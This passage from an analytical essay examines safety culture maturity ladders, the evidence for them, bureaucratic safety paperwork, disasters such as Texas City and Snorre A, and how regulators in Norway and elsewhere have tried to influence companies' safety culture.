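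Organisations also do it to show clients and inspectors that they are safe, to show themselves that they care, and to keep the management system running. One example in the talk is the "Take 5", a short risk check that workers do before starting a job. Once the company wants the check in writing, the task becomes filling in the form. The apprentice completes it in the truck while the others set up the job, and then everyone initials it. Provan also came across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic weedkiller from a hardware shop.

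Such documents take time away from other safety measures. Rae described supervisors who used to spend the whole day with their teams and now spend half of it preparing the next day's paperwork. The documents also reduce trust, because workers who get many forms they know are meant to protect somebody from blame may not believe a manager who says the next one really matters.

This casts doubt on part of Hudson's explanation. He thinks staff at a calculative company are sceptical because their beliefs haven't yet caught up with the company's good intentions. On Rae and Provan's account, the staff may have noticed that a procedure does nothing. If so, the company would do better to drop the procedure than to try to make staff believe in it. Dekker and Pitzer cite a construction study by Hallowell and Gambatese (2009) that found some measures improve safety much more than others. Support from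 senior managers, careful choice of subcontractors and the involvement of employees were among the most useful. Written safety policies, record-keeping and incident investigations were among the least useful, although auditors can easily check them.

Safety specialists do not necessarily correct this. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrate on administration, demonstrating safety and social tasks, and often cannot say what a task is for. When their advice conflicts with line managers' objectives, the objectives take priority. Changing the physical conditions of work is difficult for them within the organisation.

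Organisations also create some of the paperwork themselves. In Norwegian fish farming and coastal transport, the government had moved to simpler rules that left more to the companies, yet workers reported rapidly growing numbers of internal rules, many of which fitted the work badly. *How deregulation can become overregulation* traces the growth to the wish to make work auditable, to the way auditors operate, and to managers who felt insecure and feared liability. Another procedure gives such managers some protection, but most of the burden falls on the people who have to follow it.

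Dekker adds that each new safety initiative tends to improve safety less than the one before. That would make the calculative stage look like the limit of how safe a company can become. The company's first procedures deal with its most obvious dangers, and the injury rate falls. Later ones deal with rarer or less serious problems and the rate hardly changes, but managers who have only ever improved safety by adding procedures are likely to add more.

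Some documents become what Dekker and Pitzer, using a term from earlier research, call "fantasy documents". A safety case or a completed audit describes a complicated operation at one moment. The operation continues to change, but people treat the risk as under control because the document exists.

### Who may change a rule

A calculative company has many rules, but how people regard those rules may do more to keep it at that stage than how many there are. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two opposed views. In the first, experts at the top devise a complete set of rules that limit workers' freedom, and managers should suppress any violation as bad behaviour. In the second, the workers are the experts, and they make rules that are local and always changing. On this view, competence is largely the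 ability to adapt a rule to a situation its writers did not foresee.

In *Safety regulation*, Hale, Borys and Adams describe a practical weakness of the top-down view. They distinguish goals, which state only the result; process rules, such as an order to assess the risks before starting; and action rules, which state exactly what to do, such as wearing a hard hat on site. The more an organisation relies on action rules, the more of them it needs, and the more often it will face a situation that some rule does not fit. Accidents lead to more rules, as they did in the oil industry, and each new rule has its own exceptions, one of which may contribute to the next accident.

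Where there is no written rule, the person facing the danger still has to make one up on the spot, and for that they need time, competence, motivation and authority. Hale and colleagues therefore think the question is which level of the organisation should make the detailed rules. There is a good case for fixing them in advance for emergencies, when nobody has time to think, but a novel situation may call for the judgement of someone who knows the work.

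Hale and Borys propose combining both views in a way of managing rules in which the central task is to monitor how the rules work in practice and adapt them. A calculative company could do this by keeping its procedures, finding out which ones people follow and why they ignore the rest, and letting the people who do the work help rewrite them. A technician who knows that pressing a button does not test a gas sensor should have a way to get the test changed before the sensor fails.

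### Is halfway good enough?

Critics of bureaucratic safety do not want companies to return to the reactive stage. Dekker credits bureaucratisation with reducing harm and increasing standardisation, transparency and control. Provan and Rae told the inspectors that wearing a harness five metres above the ground and shoring up a trench three metres deep should be mandatory. One of the inspectors said such rules are "written in blood". Rae and Provan also think organisations may need safety work that prevents no injuries, because without it they could not convince others that they were doing enough, and so could not continue their main business.

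The calculative stage is a clear improvement on the reactive stage. When an alarm fails harmlessly, a calculative company at least keeps a record that someone may later read, whereas a reactive company forgets about it. A calculative company also looks for hazards before they have hurt anybody on its own site, even if it does so mechanically.

In a 2006 lecture at Delft, Andrew Hale asked whether we should try to move companies all the way up the ladder or be happy if most of them got halfway and became calculative (quoted in Goncalves Filho and Waterson). He left the question open, and complained that researchers knew little or nothing about whether companies can climb the ladder at all. If they cannot, or if only a few small ones can, getting the rest to the calculative stage would be a considerable achievement.

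The answer probably depends on where a company starts and what kind of accident it fears. Dekker and Pitzer concede that whether the usual practices still improve safety depends on how safe an industry already is, and on whether the danger is to individual workers or from the process itself. They also note that fixed routines work well in stable conditions. The checklist surgical teams use before an operation has improved patient safety partly because they go through it at a relatively calm moment. A building firm whose workers fall off scaffolding every year has a lot to gain from rules, inspections and statistics, and it can tell fairly soon from its injury figures whether they work.

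Past accidents are a poorer guide to the risk of rare disasters. Suppose one plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion each year and another has a 1 in 100 chance. The chance of twenty years without an explosion is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, at the safer plant and 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, at the other. Both will probably have a perfect record, although one is ten times as dangerous. To find out which plant they are running, managers have to look for weaknesses that have not yet caused an accident, as Hudson expects a proactive company to do.

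## How well have the ladders been tested?

If managers cannot tell from their accident record which kind of plant they run, they could look at its place on a maturity ladder instead. That helps only if the method for placing plants on the ladder is reliable and valid.

A method is reliable if it gives the same result as long as the thing it measures hasn't changed. If one group of employees calls a refinery reactive and another group calls it proactive a week later, the method is unreliable, because the refinery has hardly changed in a week. A method is valid if it measures what people think it measures. Workshops at the refinery might produce a rating of "calculative" every time and still not be valid, for example if employees choose kind descriptions because they like their supervisor. Reliability is easier to test, since assessors only have to repeat the assessment. To test validity, they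 need something to compare the result with, and it isn't obvious what that should be for culture.

### Many ladders, few tests

Goncalves Filho and Waterson looked for both kinds of test in the 41 publications they reviewed, published from January 2000 to January 2017. The main aim of 33 was to build a ladder or adapt an existing one. Four mainly applied a ladder, two mainly tested validity and two mainly tested reliability. Some of those 33 also included tests, so 11 publications in total reported a reliability test and 14 reported basic checks of validity. Eighteen reported neither.

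Many of these tests were not very demanding. A common measure of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, is high when people who agree with one question on a topic tend to agree with the others. It does not show whether a second group of employees would place the site at the same stage. The 14 basic validity checks assessed whether a ladder looked sensible and covered the right topics. Only four publications checked whether a ladder agreed with other measures that it should agree with, and two checked whether it could tell different cultures apart. Only Mark Fleming, who built the ladder that HSE adopted, did all of this, in a 2007 project for the oil and gas industry. He used site audits and interviews, and checked whether different raters gave the same scores.

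Curti and colleagues found much the same in studies from 2021 onwards. Twelve of the 17 studies presented a new or adapted ladder. Researchers tested five of the twelve for reliability and validated only two, one for a health service and one for the coal power industry, both in Indonesia. Curti and colleagues rated six of the 17 as poor. Besides tests of the ladder, the studies most often lacked any evaluation of whether attempts to improve safety had worked.

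Of the 58 publications in the two reviews, 45 build or adapt a ladder. One practical reason is that people discuss their workplace more easily in their own vocabulary. One ladder for small British construction firms runs from "starting blocks" through "walking" to "sprinting". But a good test result for one ladder doesn't necessarily apply to another with different questions, so each new version needs its own testing.

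### Are there really five stages?

Hudson, Parker and Lawrie (2006) tested their own ladder in *Investigating employee perceptions of a framework of safety culture maturity*. They split the descriptions they had written from interviews with oil executives into single statements and put these in a questionnaire for employees in the industry. They then used principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. If the five stages are distinct, the calculative statements should form one group, the proactive statements another, and so on.

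The descriptions of each level were generally consistent, but the groups only partly supported the distinctions between the five levels. Employees saw the desirable features of a safety culture as going together, and likewise the undesirable ones. For instance, someone who said that managers follow up reports would probably also say that safety meetings were useful.

One would expect this pattern if workplaces ranged from bad to good without distinct steps, or if people who are happy at work answered every question favourably. Either way, the test gives some support to the idea that some safety cultures are better than others. It gives less support to the exact boundary between the calculative and proactive stages, which matters most for the argument about legal mandates.

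### Who is in the room

A case study in Guldenmund's *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture* (2010) suggests that two groups at the same company may disagree about its stage. The questionnaire could not show whether this happens. The company was a Dutch inspection firm with 484 employees, many of whom worked with radioactive sources on building sites and in other difficult places. Eight managers and two groups of workers, of three and ten people, completed the Hearts and Minds score sheets separately. With the stages numbered from 1 to 5, the managers' average was 3.30, closest to the calculative stage, and the workers' averages were 2.23 and 2.34, closest to the reactive stage.

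Managers and workers disagreed sharply about the balance between profit and safety. Participants who could not decide between two descriptions could tick both. All ten of the managers' ticks went to the calculative or proactive descriptions, while eight of the workers' fourteen went to the pathological or reactive ones. Some participants also seemed to misunderstand the questions, or used their answers to praise their own group or criticise another.

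A separate questionnaire, which 187 employees returned, gave more favourable results. The employees reported that they mostly followed the rules and watched for danger. Guldenmund thinks the two methods measured different things. The ladder descriptions are largely about running a safety management system, which the firm did not have. The firm gave its workers excellent equipment and more training than the law required, then left them very much to themselves.

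According to the firm's records, nobody had died or been severely injured in its 70 years. Guldenmund concedes that this may have been luck, but doubts that a "reactive" culture is enough reason to call the firm's safety weak. The diagnosis did not much bother the managers, who thought climbing the ladder would cost more than it was worth.

A British study, Foster and Hoult's *The Safety Journey* (2013), found closer agreement. It describes a ladder that staff at the mining company UK Coal used to rate how well each mine put twelve safety management standards into practice. At one deep mine, the management team made the first assessment. Groups that included managers, supervisors and operators made later ones, and their combined results closely matched the first. This is encouraging, but workers in these mixed groups may not have said what they thought in front of their boss. Guldenmund,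 who assessed managers and workers separately, found a gap of about one stage.

### Do higher stages have fewer accidents?

A stronger test of validity is whether organisations at higher stages have fewer accidents. Foster and Hoult do not compare their maturity ratings with accident rates, though UK Coal was a good setting for doing so. The company had gone almost seven years without a fatal accident, then had seven in its deep mines between 2006 and 2009. It introduced its new safety management system in 2010, and staff at the three deep mines made their first ratings in April 2011 as a baseline for later comparison. Even with a comparison to accident rates, three mines would have been too few to settle the question.

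The ratings themselves give some cause for caution. Nobody placed any of the twelve standards at the lowest stage. A quarter of the responses on risk management were at the highest stage, mainly because crews routinely assessed the risks before starting a task. Foster and Hoult call the hazards and controls in those assessments "very generic", though they think the habit still reinforced safety. An assessor who knew about the apprentice filling in a "Take 5" in the truck might have given a lower rating.

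DuPont, which sells safety consulting along with its Bradley Curve, has far more data. DuPont says its 2009 study demonstrated a direct correlation between the strength of a site's safety culture and its injury rate. The study drew on 427,000 survey responses from more than 1,800 sites in 64 industries and 41 countries. In its account of the study, DuPont does not give the size of the correlation or say whether it allowed for differences between industries.

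Those differences could produce the whole correlation. Suppose ten insurance offices are at stage 4 with one injury per million hours worked, and ten foundries are at stage 2 with ten injuries per million hours. Across all twenty sites, a higher stage goes with far fewer injuries. But foundry work is more dangerous than office work, so these figures cannot show whether a foundry that rose to stage 4 would have fewer injuries than before.

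*The relationship between safety climate and injury rates across industries* checks for this problem. It looks at safety climate, meaning what employees think about safety at a particular time, which many researchers treat as the surface of safety culture. Companies with a better climate had fewer injury claims, but the association disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the national injury rate in each company's industry. The paper warns that this adjustment may have removed part of a real effect, or that the study may have been too small to detect one. The result is a good reason not to rely on figures that pool 64 industries, but it does not show that culture makes no difference.

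Stemn, Bofinger and colleagues (2019), in *Examining the relationship between safety culture maturity and safety performance*, avoided the problem by studying only one industry. They surveyed 828 employees at four large gold mines in Ghana, using a ladder with five levels and 13 elements. The mines with lower incident rates consistently had higher maturity scores, and the correlation was strong for most elements.

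This is better evidence than DuPont's. The survey of 828 people gives a fairly precise score for each mine, but it covers only four mines. Four mines can be ranked in 24 ways, so scores unrelated to safety would still put them in exactly the right order by chance one time in 24. Differences in equipment or geology might also explain the pattern.

Causation could also run the other way, since employees who have seen few accidents have good reason to rate their mine highly. *Risk weighted safety culture profiling*, a paper from a safety consultancy, objects on similar grounds to comparing past incident rates with present opinions. It adds that managers sometimes press employees for positive answers, and that contract workers on large projects may say everything is fine because they fear being sent home.

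Differences in reporting can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. If people at a proactive mine report every cut and people at a reactive one hide what they can, the proactive mine may have the higher recorded injury rate even though fewer people get hurt. A better study would first rate many similar sites, then follow them for several years and count injuries that are hard to hide.

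### What injury rates missed at Texas City

Even that study would be a flawed way to learn about disasters. On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety culture and management at its five US refineries. The panel reported in January 2007.

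The panel found that BP had emphasised personal safety, which means preventing injuries to individuals at work, and had done well at it, but had not given the same emphasis to process safety, which covers fires and explosions. It concluded, in a passage quoted in a news report by Izundu, that BP had wrongly taken improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety. The US Department of Energy (2007) drew the same lesson in a safety advisory, noting that BP tracked some measures relevant to process safety but that its use of injury rates made the risk harder for it to see.

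BP was not unusual in this. The CSB, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, found that the oil refining and chemical sectors had no effective set of indicators for process safety. Companies typically counted "slips, trips and falls". Handrails help prevent falls but don't control the pressure in a vessel, so a company can get better at preventing falls while neglecting process safety.

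This limits what any comparison of stages with injury rates can show. If the Ghanaian result held in a thousand mines, researchers would know that a mine's stage on the ladder is related to everyday injuries, but not whether it is related to explosions. A researcher who had tested a ladder against injury rates at BP's refineries before 2005 might have judged it accurate if it rated those refineries highly.

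Counting disasters doesn't solve the problem, because there are too few of them. Suppose that calculative plants have a 1 in 500 chance of an explosion each year and proactive plants a 1 in 1,000 chance. A researcher who follows 100 plants of each kind for ten years can expect two explosions in the first group and one in the second. But there is about a 39% chance that the proactive plants will have at least as many explosions as the calculative ones, despite having half the risk. Researchers could instead compare stages using warning signs such as small gas leaks or overdue tests of safety equipment, but the results would then depend on how well those signs predict disasters.

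### A survey before a blowout

Another way to test an assessment is to compare it with what investigators find after a serious accident. Antonsen did this in *Assessing safety culture*, using a 2003 safety culture survey of employees on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, and two investigations of an incident there in 2004. Statoil, which ran the platform, had lost control of a well during drilling work, and gas escaped under the sea. Goncalves Filho and Waterson report that the survey and the investigations described the culture in dramatically different ways, and that Antonsen therefore doubted whether such assessments can predict anything.

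The survey used a questionnaire rather than a ladder workshop, but both methods rely on what employees say about their own workplace. The comparison is also limited because investigators know that something has gone badly wrong and look for causes, so they would probably find faults in a good organisation too. The disagreement shows that at least one description was misleading, but it does not prove that the survey was.

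It may also be that no single description fits. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, trace the incident to a culture of optimising business performance that had extended to safety-critical work. They credit the crew's imagination with saving the platform. An assessor would place the platform low on the ladder based on what led to the blowout, but much higher based on how the crew responded.

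### What moves a company up?

The tests so far concern a company's place on the ladder at one time. The word "maturity" also implies that companies develop through the stages in order, and there is even less evidence for that. Foster and Hoult, like Hudson, think that an organisation cannot skip a level, and they too offer no evidence of companies that tried. They report that Fleming said only that skipping one was difficult.

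Goncalves Filho and Waterson compare the idea of steady progress to "Whig" history, which presents the past as inevitable progress towards liberty and enlightenment. Their point about relapses, mentioned earlier, is one objection to the idea. Another is that a company may not have a single culture to develop. At Guldenmund's inspection firm, everyone paid constant attention to radiation but much less to other dangers. If the firm improved its handling of radiation and grew more careless about deep excavations, it would be hard to say whether its safety culture had advanced or slipped back.

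They also object that few of the publications they reviewed identified the theory of safety culture behind the ladder. Calling something a stage implies that some process moves organisations to the next one, and the publications rarely described it. This objection is a little unfair to Hudson, who borrowed a theory from research on how people quit smoking and drinking. But that theory is about individuals. It might explain how a supervisor comes to take risk assessments seriously, but not how thousands of people with different jobs and bosses move together from calculative to proactive, or what happens when many of them leave.

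Nobody can use the ladder alone to predict the effect of a new law without a tested account of what moves a company up. In his 2006 lecture, Andrew Hale said that studies following companies over time were "desperately needed". Neither review describes a body of such studies since then.

### A tool for discussion

Defenders of the ladders can accept much of this criticism, because many of them, like King, never meant the ladders as measuring instruments. Guldenmund likewise thinks the useful part of a Hearts and Minds workshop is the discussion after the scoring. If managers choose "proactive" and workers choose "reactive", their disagreement makes the score unreliable as a measurement, but it also shows the facilitator something the managers need to hear.

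Goncalves Filho and Waterson are sympathetic to this view. They suggest that the process of using a ladder may matter more to people who work in safety than the result, and that employees who take part may feel the conclusions are their own. The inspection firm said it recognised the picture and would work on the recommendations. Its managers were indifferent to being labelled "reactive", which suggests they cared more about particular problems, such as the lack of visits to work sites, than about the label.

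This is a good defence of the workshop, but it does not help outsiders who want to know a company's stage. Regulators, investors and journalists do not take part in the discussion and see only the score, which may come mostly from managers. Goncalves Filho and Waterson also mention the risk of "gaming" when organisations compare their results, for example in league tables.

*The Science of Safety Culture*, by the Construction Safety Research Alliance at the University of Colorado, argues that a safety culture can never be expressed as a percentage or a ranking, and that researchers would have to spend months or even years inside an organisation to study its culture properly. The alliance also considers it a fallacy to count policies, training records and managers' site visits and call the total "culture". It recommends measuring these separately, and judging the visits by their quality as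 well as their number.

Outsiders can still use the ladder's descriptions to come up with questions. They can ask what happened to the last ten fault reports, who may change a procedure that doesn't work, and whether managers have ever stopped production because of a warning. They can put the same questions to workers without their managers present, and check the answers against records. Finding that seven of the ten reports got no reply is useful whether or not the calculative stage exists. A claim that the whole company "is calculative" needs much more support, and anyone who makes that claim about an oil company or an AI developer should say which practices it is based on and who described them.

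## Why might legal mandates lift a safety culture, and why might they trap it?

Hudson thought that the effect of a safety law depends on how mature a company's safety culture already is, so a requirement that makes a careless company take safety seriously may hold back a careful one.

### How the law gets a company started

Managers at a pathological company respond, if at all, to what Hudson calls old-fashioned legalistic control and threats. A regulator can force such a company to set up hazard assessments and procedures before anyone there values them. People may come to believe in them after working with them for a while, as Reason thought. Hudson adds that some companies start without outside pressure, as Shell did in the 1980s.

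Legal threats only work on companies that take them seriously. *New Strategies for Safety Regulators* (Hopkins, 2005) describes how factory inspectors traditionally tried to persuade employers who broke the rules, and prosecuted mainly when an employer defied them or someone got hurt. Few employers complied as a result. In the 1970s, inspectors in the United States began to penalise every violation they found, and Hopkins cites good evidence that this reduced accident rates. But small fines can become a routine expense. Australian inspectors prosecuted one very large company dozens of times in the 1970s and 1980s with no apparent effect. The company usually pleaded guilty, which kept its senior people out of court, and a spokesman told Hopkins that it did not see the prosecutions as "pivotal events".

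Executives seem to be more attentive when they are personally liable. For decades, Australian directors could be held personally accountable for environmental offences but not for safety offences, and Hopkins reports that they were far more concerned about the environment than about safety.

The law may also change who wins arguments inside a company. Safety specialists tend to lose when their advice conflicts with line managers' objectives. Hopkins argues that they have more "clout" if they can appeal to a regulator. For example, an adviser who wants to shut down a pump for repairs is in a stronger position if the manager knows that an inspector will ask about the pump next month.

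Most of this evidence concerns compliance and accidents, and shows little about what people believe. A company might do everything the law requires out of fear, and stop as soon as inspectors lose interest.

### How the regulator becomes an obstacle

Hudson argues that moving beyond the calculative stage often means dropping specialist staff and parts of the management system. These helped the company reach that stage, but the law may still require them.

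Suppose a refinery crew want to replace a forty-page procedure for hot work, such as welding, with two pages they wrote themselves and a conversation before each job. If the law requires the long version, an inspector can easily see the violation but has only the crew's word that the short version is safer. Hudson thinks most regulators care more about the letter of the law than its spirit, and may well discourage such an experiment even if it would improve safety.

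Other companies stay where they are because the rules give them no reason to improve. Hopkins describes a "compliance mentality", in which employers follow detailed rules without understanding the risks behind them and don't look for better ways to control those risks. Rules also lag behind technology, so a company that treats them as a complete list of its dangers will probably miss the dangers that no rule covers.

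Hudson bases his argument on his experience, mainly with Shell, rather than on a test. His 1999 and 2001 papers do not compare similar companies under stricter and looser laws, or name a company that a regulator held back. Others have still repeated the claim. *The Perception of Occupational Safety and Health (OSH) Regulation and Innovation Efficiency*, a study of construction firms in South Korea, draws on Hudson's account in stating that excessive regulation hinders the growth of a company's safety culture.

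### Hudson's remedies

Hudson calls goal-setting law the simplest remedy, because it lets a company drop a procedure if it can reach the same goal another way. But Hopkins points out that where the regulator's acceptance of a safety case is required, a company breaks the law if it then departs from the management system described there, so it has in effect written detailed rules for itself.

Holding companies to their own safety promises could discourage them from making ambitious ones, because a cautious lawyer would advise them to promise less. For example, a plant that promised to test its gas sensors every month but managed only ten months out of twelve would have broken its promise twice. A plant that promised one test a year and carried it out would have a clean record, although the first plant tested ten times as often.

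Hudson's second remedy would remove this penalty. Regulators would judge companies by what they aspire to and how hard they try, as well as by results. Inspectors might then scrutinise a company that met low standards more than one that fell short of very high ones. Hudson conceded that no such regime existed, and that the law makes few allowances for a good track record when something goes wrong. It is also unclear how an inspector would recognise what he calls "whole-hearted commitment", since a company that won't be punished for missing an ambitious target risks nothing by announcing one.

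He also suggests fewer audits for advanced companies, which some regulators had already tried. He reasons that people in such companies tell each other what is wrong, so the companies more or less continuously audit themselves. Inspectors could then check the culture instead of the detailed activities, and the companies that had tried hardest would save money.

The obvious objection is that the regulator may misjudge the culture. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies are advanced, and that inspectors classify each company correctly 80% of the time. They will recognise 16 of the 20 advanced companies but also mistake 16 of the other 80 for advanced. Half of the 32 companies that get lighter audits will not deserve them, and with fewer visits the inspectors will take longer to notice the mistake. Regulators can misjudge a company even when they have good evidence against it. The Australian company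 with dozens of prosecutions was allowed to keep providing its own workers' compensation insurance, a privilege meant for large companies that could demonstrate good safety management.

### Should regulators leave culture alone?

In the title of a 2013 chapter, Grote and Weichbrodt, who study how organisations use rules, say regulators should "stay away from safety culture and stick to rules instead". They want regulators to focus on safety management systems, which inspectors can examine and companies can change more easily than culture.

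Bernard (2024), in *Responsive Regulation, Trust, and Intrinsic Motivation Within the Nuclear Industry*, sums up the reasons for this view: culture is abstract, hard to quantify, hard to influence from a distance, and impossible to impose through detailed rules. Norway's oil companies have had a legal duty since 2002 to encourage a sound safety culture. *Regulating the Intangible*, a study of that industry, also raises a problem of fairness with such a duty: how can a company know whether it complies, and how could a regulator punish it for having the wrong culture? The study reports that in 2013 the IAEA advised nuclear regulators to set a general requirement on management systems rather than detailed requirements on culture.

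Hudson would agree with much of this for companies at the lower stages, where he wants the law to require systems. He disagrees about what inspectors should look at once a company has those systems.

If inspectors look only at the management system, they may end up regulating paperwork. When Provan and Rae spoke to Australian inspectors, their host asked what evidence inspectors rely on when they try to influence frontline work by regulating management systems. Rae and Provan's own research suggests there may not be much. Hopkins complains that routine audits soon turn into box-ticking. For example, auditors ask whether workers have been trained, but research on major accidents has found cases where workers had been trained inadequately.

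Hopkins wants inspectors to "audit the auditor" by checking the same things as the company's own auditors and looking for what they missed. An inspector might find a useless procedure that everyone follows, like the button test on the gas sensor. Hopkins thinks more embarrassing discoveries are better because they give the company more reason to improve its audits. This seems a good answer to the worry about paperwork, and inspectors can do it without deciding what stage the company has reached.

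A different objection is that regulators influence culture whether they mean to or not. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2024) notes that some regulatory officials hesitate to consider how their own culture and practices affect the companies they oversee. McBride (2021), in *The Safety Culture of the Regulator*, writes that people became more aware of how much culture matters within regulatory bodies after the Fukushima nuclear accident. If inspectors punish a company for every fault it reports, its staff will probably report fewer faults, even if the inspectors never mention culture.

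Bernard goes further and defends direct observation of culture, based on experience at Bel V, which provides technical support to nuclear regulation in Belgium. Its inspectors write down what they notice about a plant's safety culture after every contact, and Bel V discusses the main results with the plant. At one plant, people were so confident in their processes that they played down what workers actually did. They also tended to think nothing could be done about human and organisational factors (HOF), which Bel V called "HOF-fatalism".

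Several weeks after the plant received this assessment, its head of safety gave Bernard, an inspector, a long explanation of HOF-fatalism and why it was a critical issue for the plant, not realizing at first that Bernard had written the assessment. Bernard takes this as a sign that people at the plant had begun to think differently, but concedes that it involved only one director, who had an interest in good relations with the regulator. The episode does not show that anyone else at the plant changed their mind or how they worked.

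Bernard's more useful point is that greater trust need not mean less control. Bel V learned from the observations which parts of the plant it could trust, but it also found more to check. A regulator could therefore pay attention to culture without offering lighter audits in return, so its misjudgements of culture would do less harm.

### Six links between a regulator and an accident

All these proposals depend on a long chain of people. Nævestad, Hesjevoll and Elvik (2021), in *How can regulatory authorities improve safety in organizations by influencing safety culture*, reviewed studies of regulators' attempts to influence safety culture in transport and in Norway's oil industry. They found at least six relationships between such an attempt and the number of accidents, and an attempt can succeed or fail at each. To see how, suppose a new rule tells companies to make sure that their gas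 alarms would work in a real leak:

1. Rules and regulators: Inspectors have to understand the rule and be willing to use it. Some may just add "alarms tested?" to their checklist.
2. Regulators and companies: The company has to take the inspectors seriously, and they have to accept a sensible solution that they did not expect.
3. Managers and employees: Managers have to provide test gas and time, and technicians have to believe that managers want honest results.
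4. Shared ways of thinking and acting: Nævestad and colleagues treat these as the two main elements of safety culture. The technicians may start to use test gas because they have to, and only later come to distrust an alarm that nobody has tested properly.
5. Safety culture and behaviour: The crew have to carry out the test on a busy night, when it would be easy to skip it.
6. Behaviour and accidents: The test has to matter. It will not prevent an explosion if the gas ignites before anyone can respond to the alarm.

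If each of the six links independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 80% each, it would be about 26%. Nobody knows the real figures, but a well-written law could fail without any one group doing badly.

The list also shows which links are in dispute. Hudson's complaint about inspectors who insist on the letter of the law concerns the second link, and Reason's hope that action changes belief concerns the fourth. Under Grote and Weichbrodt's proposal, inspectors would not have to judge the fourth link, but a management system still has to affect what crews do before it can prevent an accident.

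### What each side should expect to see

Hudson's argument and the objections to it lead to different predictions about what companies will do after a safety law takes effect.

| | If the law lifts companies | If the law traps companies |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest companies | They improve most | They produce the documents and change little else |
| Leading companies | They keep their existing practices | They drop practices that the law does not require |
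| Practices beyond the law | Companies add them once the required ones are in place | Companies stop adding them |
| Documents | Companies adapt them to their own hazards | Companies' documents grow alike |
| Hazards | They decrease as the paperwork improves | They stay the same while the paperwork improves |

None of these signs is conclusive. The weakest companies may improve most even if the law has no effect, because a company that scores very badly one year has often had some bad luck and will tend to score better the next. For the same reason, the highest scorers will tend to score worse. It would help to compare companies covered by the law with similar ones that are not.

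The reasons for a change matter too. A company may drop a practice because it never prevented any accidents, in which case safety is no worse. It may add one because it expects a stricter law next year, which is weak evidence of what it believes about safety. Companies may have similar documents because they copied a good method from one another. The similarity is more worrying when their hazards differ, because a copied plan may cover hazards that a site doesn't have.

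The state of the hazards is the most important sign and the hardest to observe, especially since a law may reduce one kind of accident and not another. In *One size fits all*, Størkersen, Antonsen and Kongsvik (2017) studied Norwegian passenger shipping under safety management rules and found that personal injuries had decreased while ship accidents had increased. The procedures for preventing injuries suited the seafarers' professional values. But they also found that the growth of procedures harmed safety-critical tasks such as navigation, and they think this may explain the increase in groundings and other ship accidents.

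Both sets of predictions can also be right, for different companies. Suppose six companies in an industry are at stage 1 and four are at stage 4, and some years after a new law all ten are at stage 3. The average has risen from 2.2 to 3, but the four best companies have got worse. This would be a good trade if most of the danger came from the six careless companies, but a bad one if the four leaders did the most dangerous work.

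## What happened when regulators and clients tried to raise safety culture?

Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands have each tried to raise safety culture from outside the company. Their experience bears on Hudson's argument about regulators and on the two sets of predictions above, though none of them set out to test either. Norway put a duty to have a sound culture into its petroleum regulations. Sweden's transport regulator made culture a key part of its strategy for supervising companies. In the Netherlands, rail and construction clients ask contractors to prove their place on a certified version of Hudson's ladder. Regulators have other options too. Nævestad, Hesjevoll and colleagues (2019) review regulators' experience and discuss eleven strategies, five based on rules and six on advice.

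### Norway writes culture into the law

Norway's petroleum regulations mostly set goals and let companies devise their own safety systems. Unions have a recognised say, and the regulator relies more on persuasion than on penalties. Since 2002 the regulations have also required companies to promote a "sound" health, safety and environment culture, a rule no other authority had at the time. The original wording added that this culture should help ensure that "everyone who takes part in petroleum activities takes on responsibility".

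The regulator, first the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate and later the Petroleum Safety Authority, published a booklet that deliberately left each company to define a sound culture. Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik (2015), in *'Culture' as a tool and stumbling block for learning*, analysed the regulator's documents and found that the booklet contains several definitions of culture that don't fit together. One passage defines culture as a group's knowledge, values and attitudes, and the next also includes technology, economics and law. A company could justify almost any programme with a definition that broad.

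Officials had wanted companies to examine management and working conditions. Many companies instead bought programmes from consultants to change how individual workers thought and behaved. One official, interviewed for *Regulating the Intangible*, recalled surveys that consultants offered as a complete answer, personal safety contracts, and T-shirts that read "I am responsible for safety here". Another had feared from the start that the clause would be "food for the consultants".

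Bye and colleagues think the regulator may have encouraged this response. In November 2002, two containers crushed a worker to death during an offshore lifting operation. The investigators found that workers often broke procedures together, and that managers knew this and had not acted. They took the violations as evidence of a poor culture and concluded that the new clause had been breached. But they also listed culture among the causes of the violations, which made their reasoning circular. This explanation also leaves out what a company would need to know, such as whether the lifting procedure suited the job. A manager who read the report could reasonably conclude that the regulator judged culture by whether workers followed procedures, and that the remedy was to make them do so.

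The early investigations that mentioned culture caused trouble for the regulator as well. According to its officials, newspapers wrote about the companies' poor cultures, and one company's share price fell. Companies and unions accused the regulator of exaggerating, and the unions took one report as an insult to their members. The argument drew attention away from the investigators' findings.

The regulator then used the word very sparingly and adopted a policy of not using the clause as the legal basis for orders to companies. Investigators considered invoking it in three cases in 2012 and 2013 but decided against it. In 2011 the regulator also reworded the clause, dropping "everyone" and telling companies to encourage a sound culture through continuous work to reduce risk. The guidelines now describe culture as something that develops between people and the conditions they work in, not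 as a quality of individuals. They name the behaviour of managers at every level as a key element.

### Did the Norwegian clause do any good?

About ten years after the clause took effect, Norway had a legal duty that nobody had defined and that the regulator did not intend to enforce with orders. *Regulating the Intangible* still reaches a fairly favourable conclusion. The researchers interviewed eight people from the regulator and thirteen from the industry, for about an hour each, and looked at culture programmes in three Norwegian oil companies. They asked the interviewees to recall how the clause came about, how the regulator used it and how the companies developed their programmes.

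Many engineers at the regulator at first found culture too vague to work with, and one official worried that they would turn it into a checklist. The interviewees said they didn't, and that the engineers gradually came to see a use for the clause. One engineer was ready to defend the clause "from here to eternity" but hoped nobody would ever base a decision on it.

Officials valued the clause on safety culture mainly because it let them raise new subjects with top managers. They asked managers what information on their desks told them how things were going. The managers couldn't answer, and cited their monthly accident statistics instead. This is a good question to put to a calculative company. Officials told Bye and colleagues that they needed the clause to ask it, because the regulations must authorise everything they take up with the industry.

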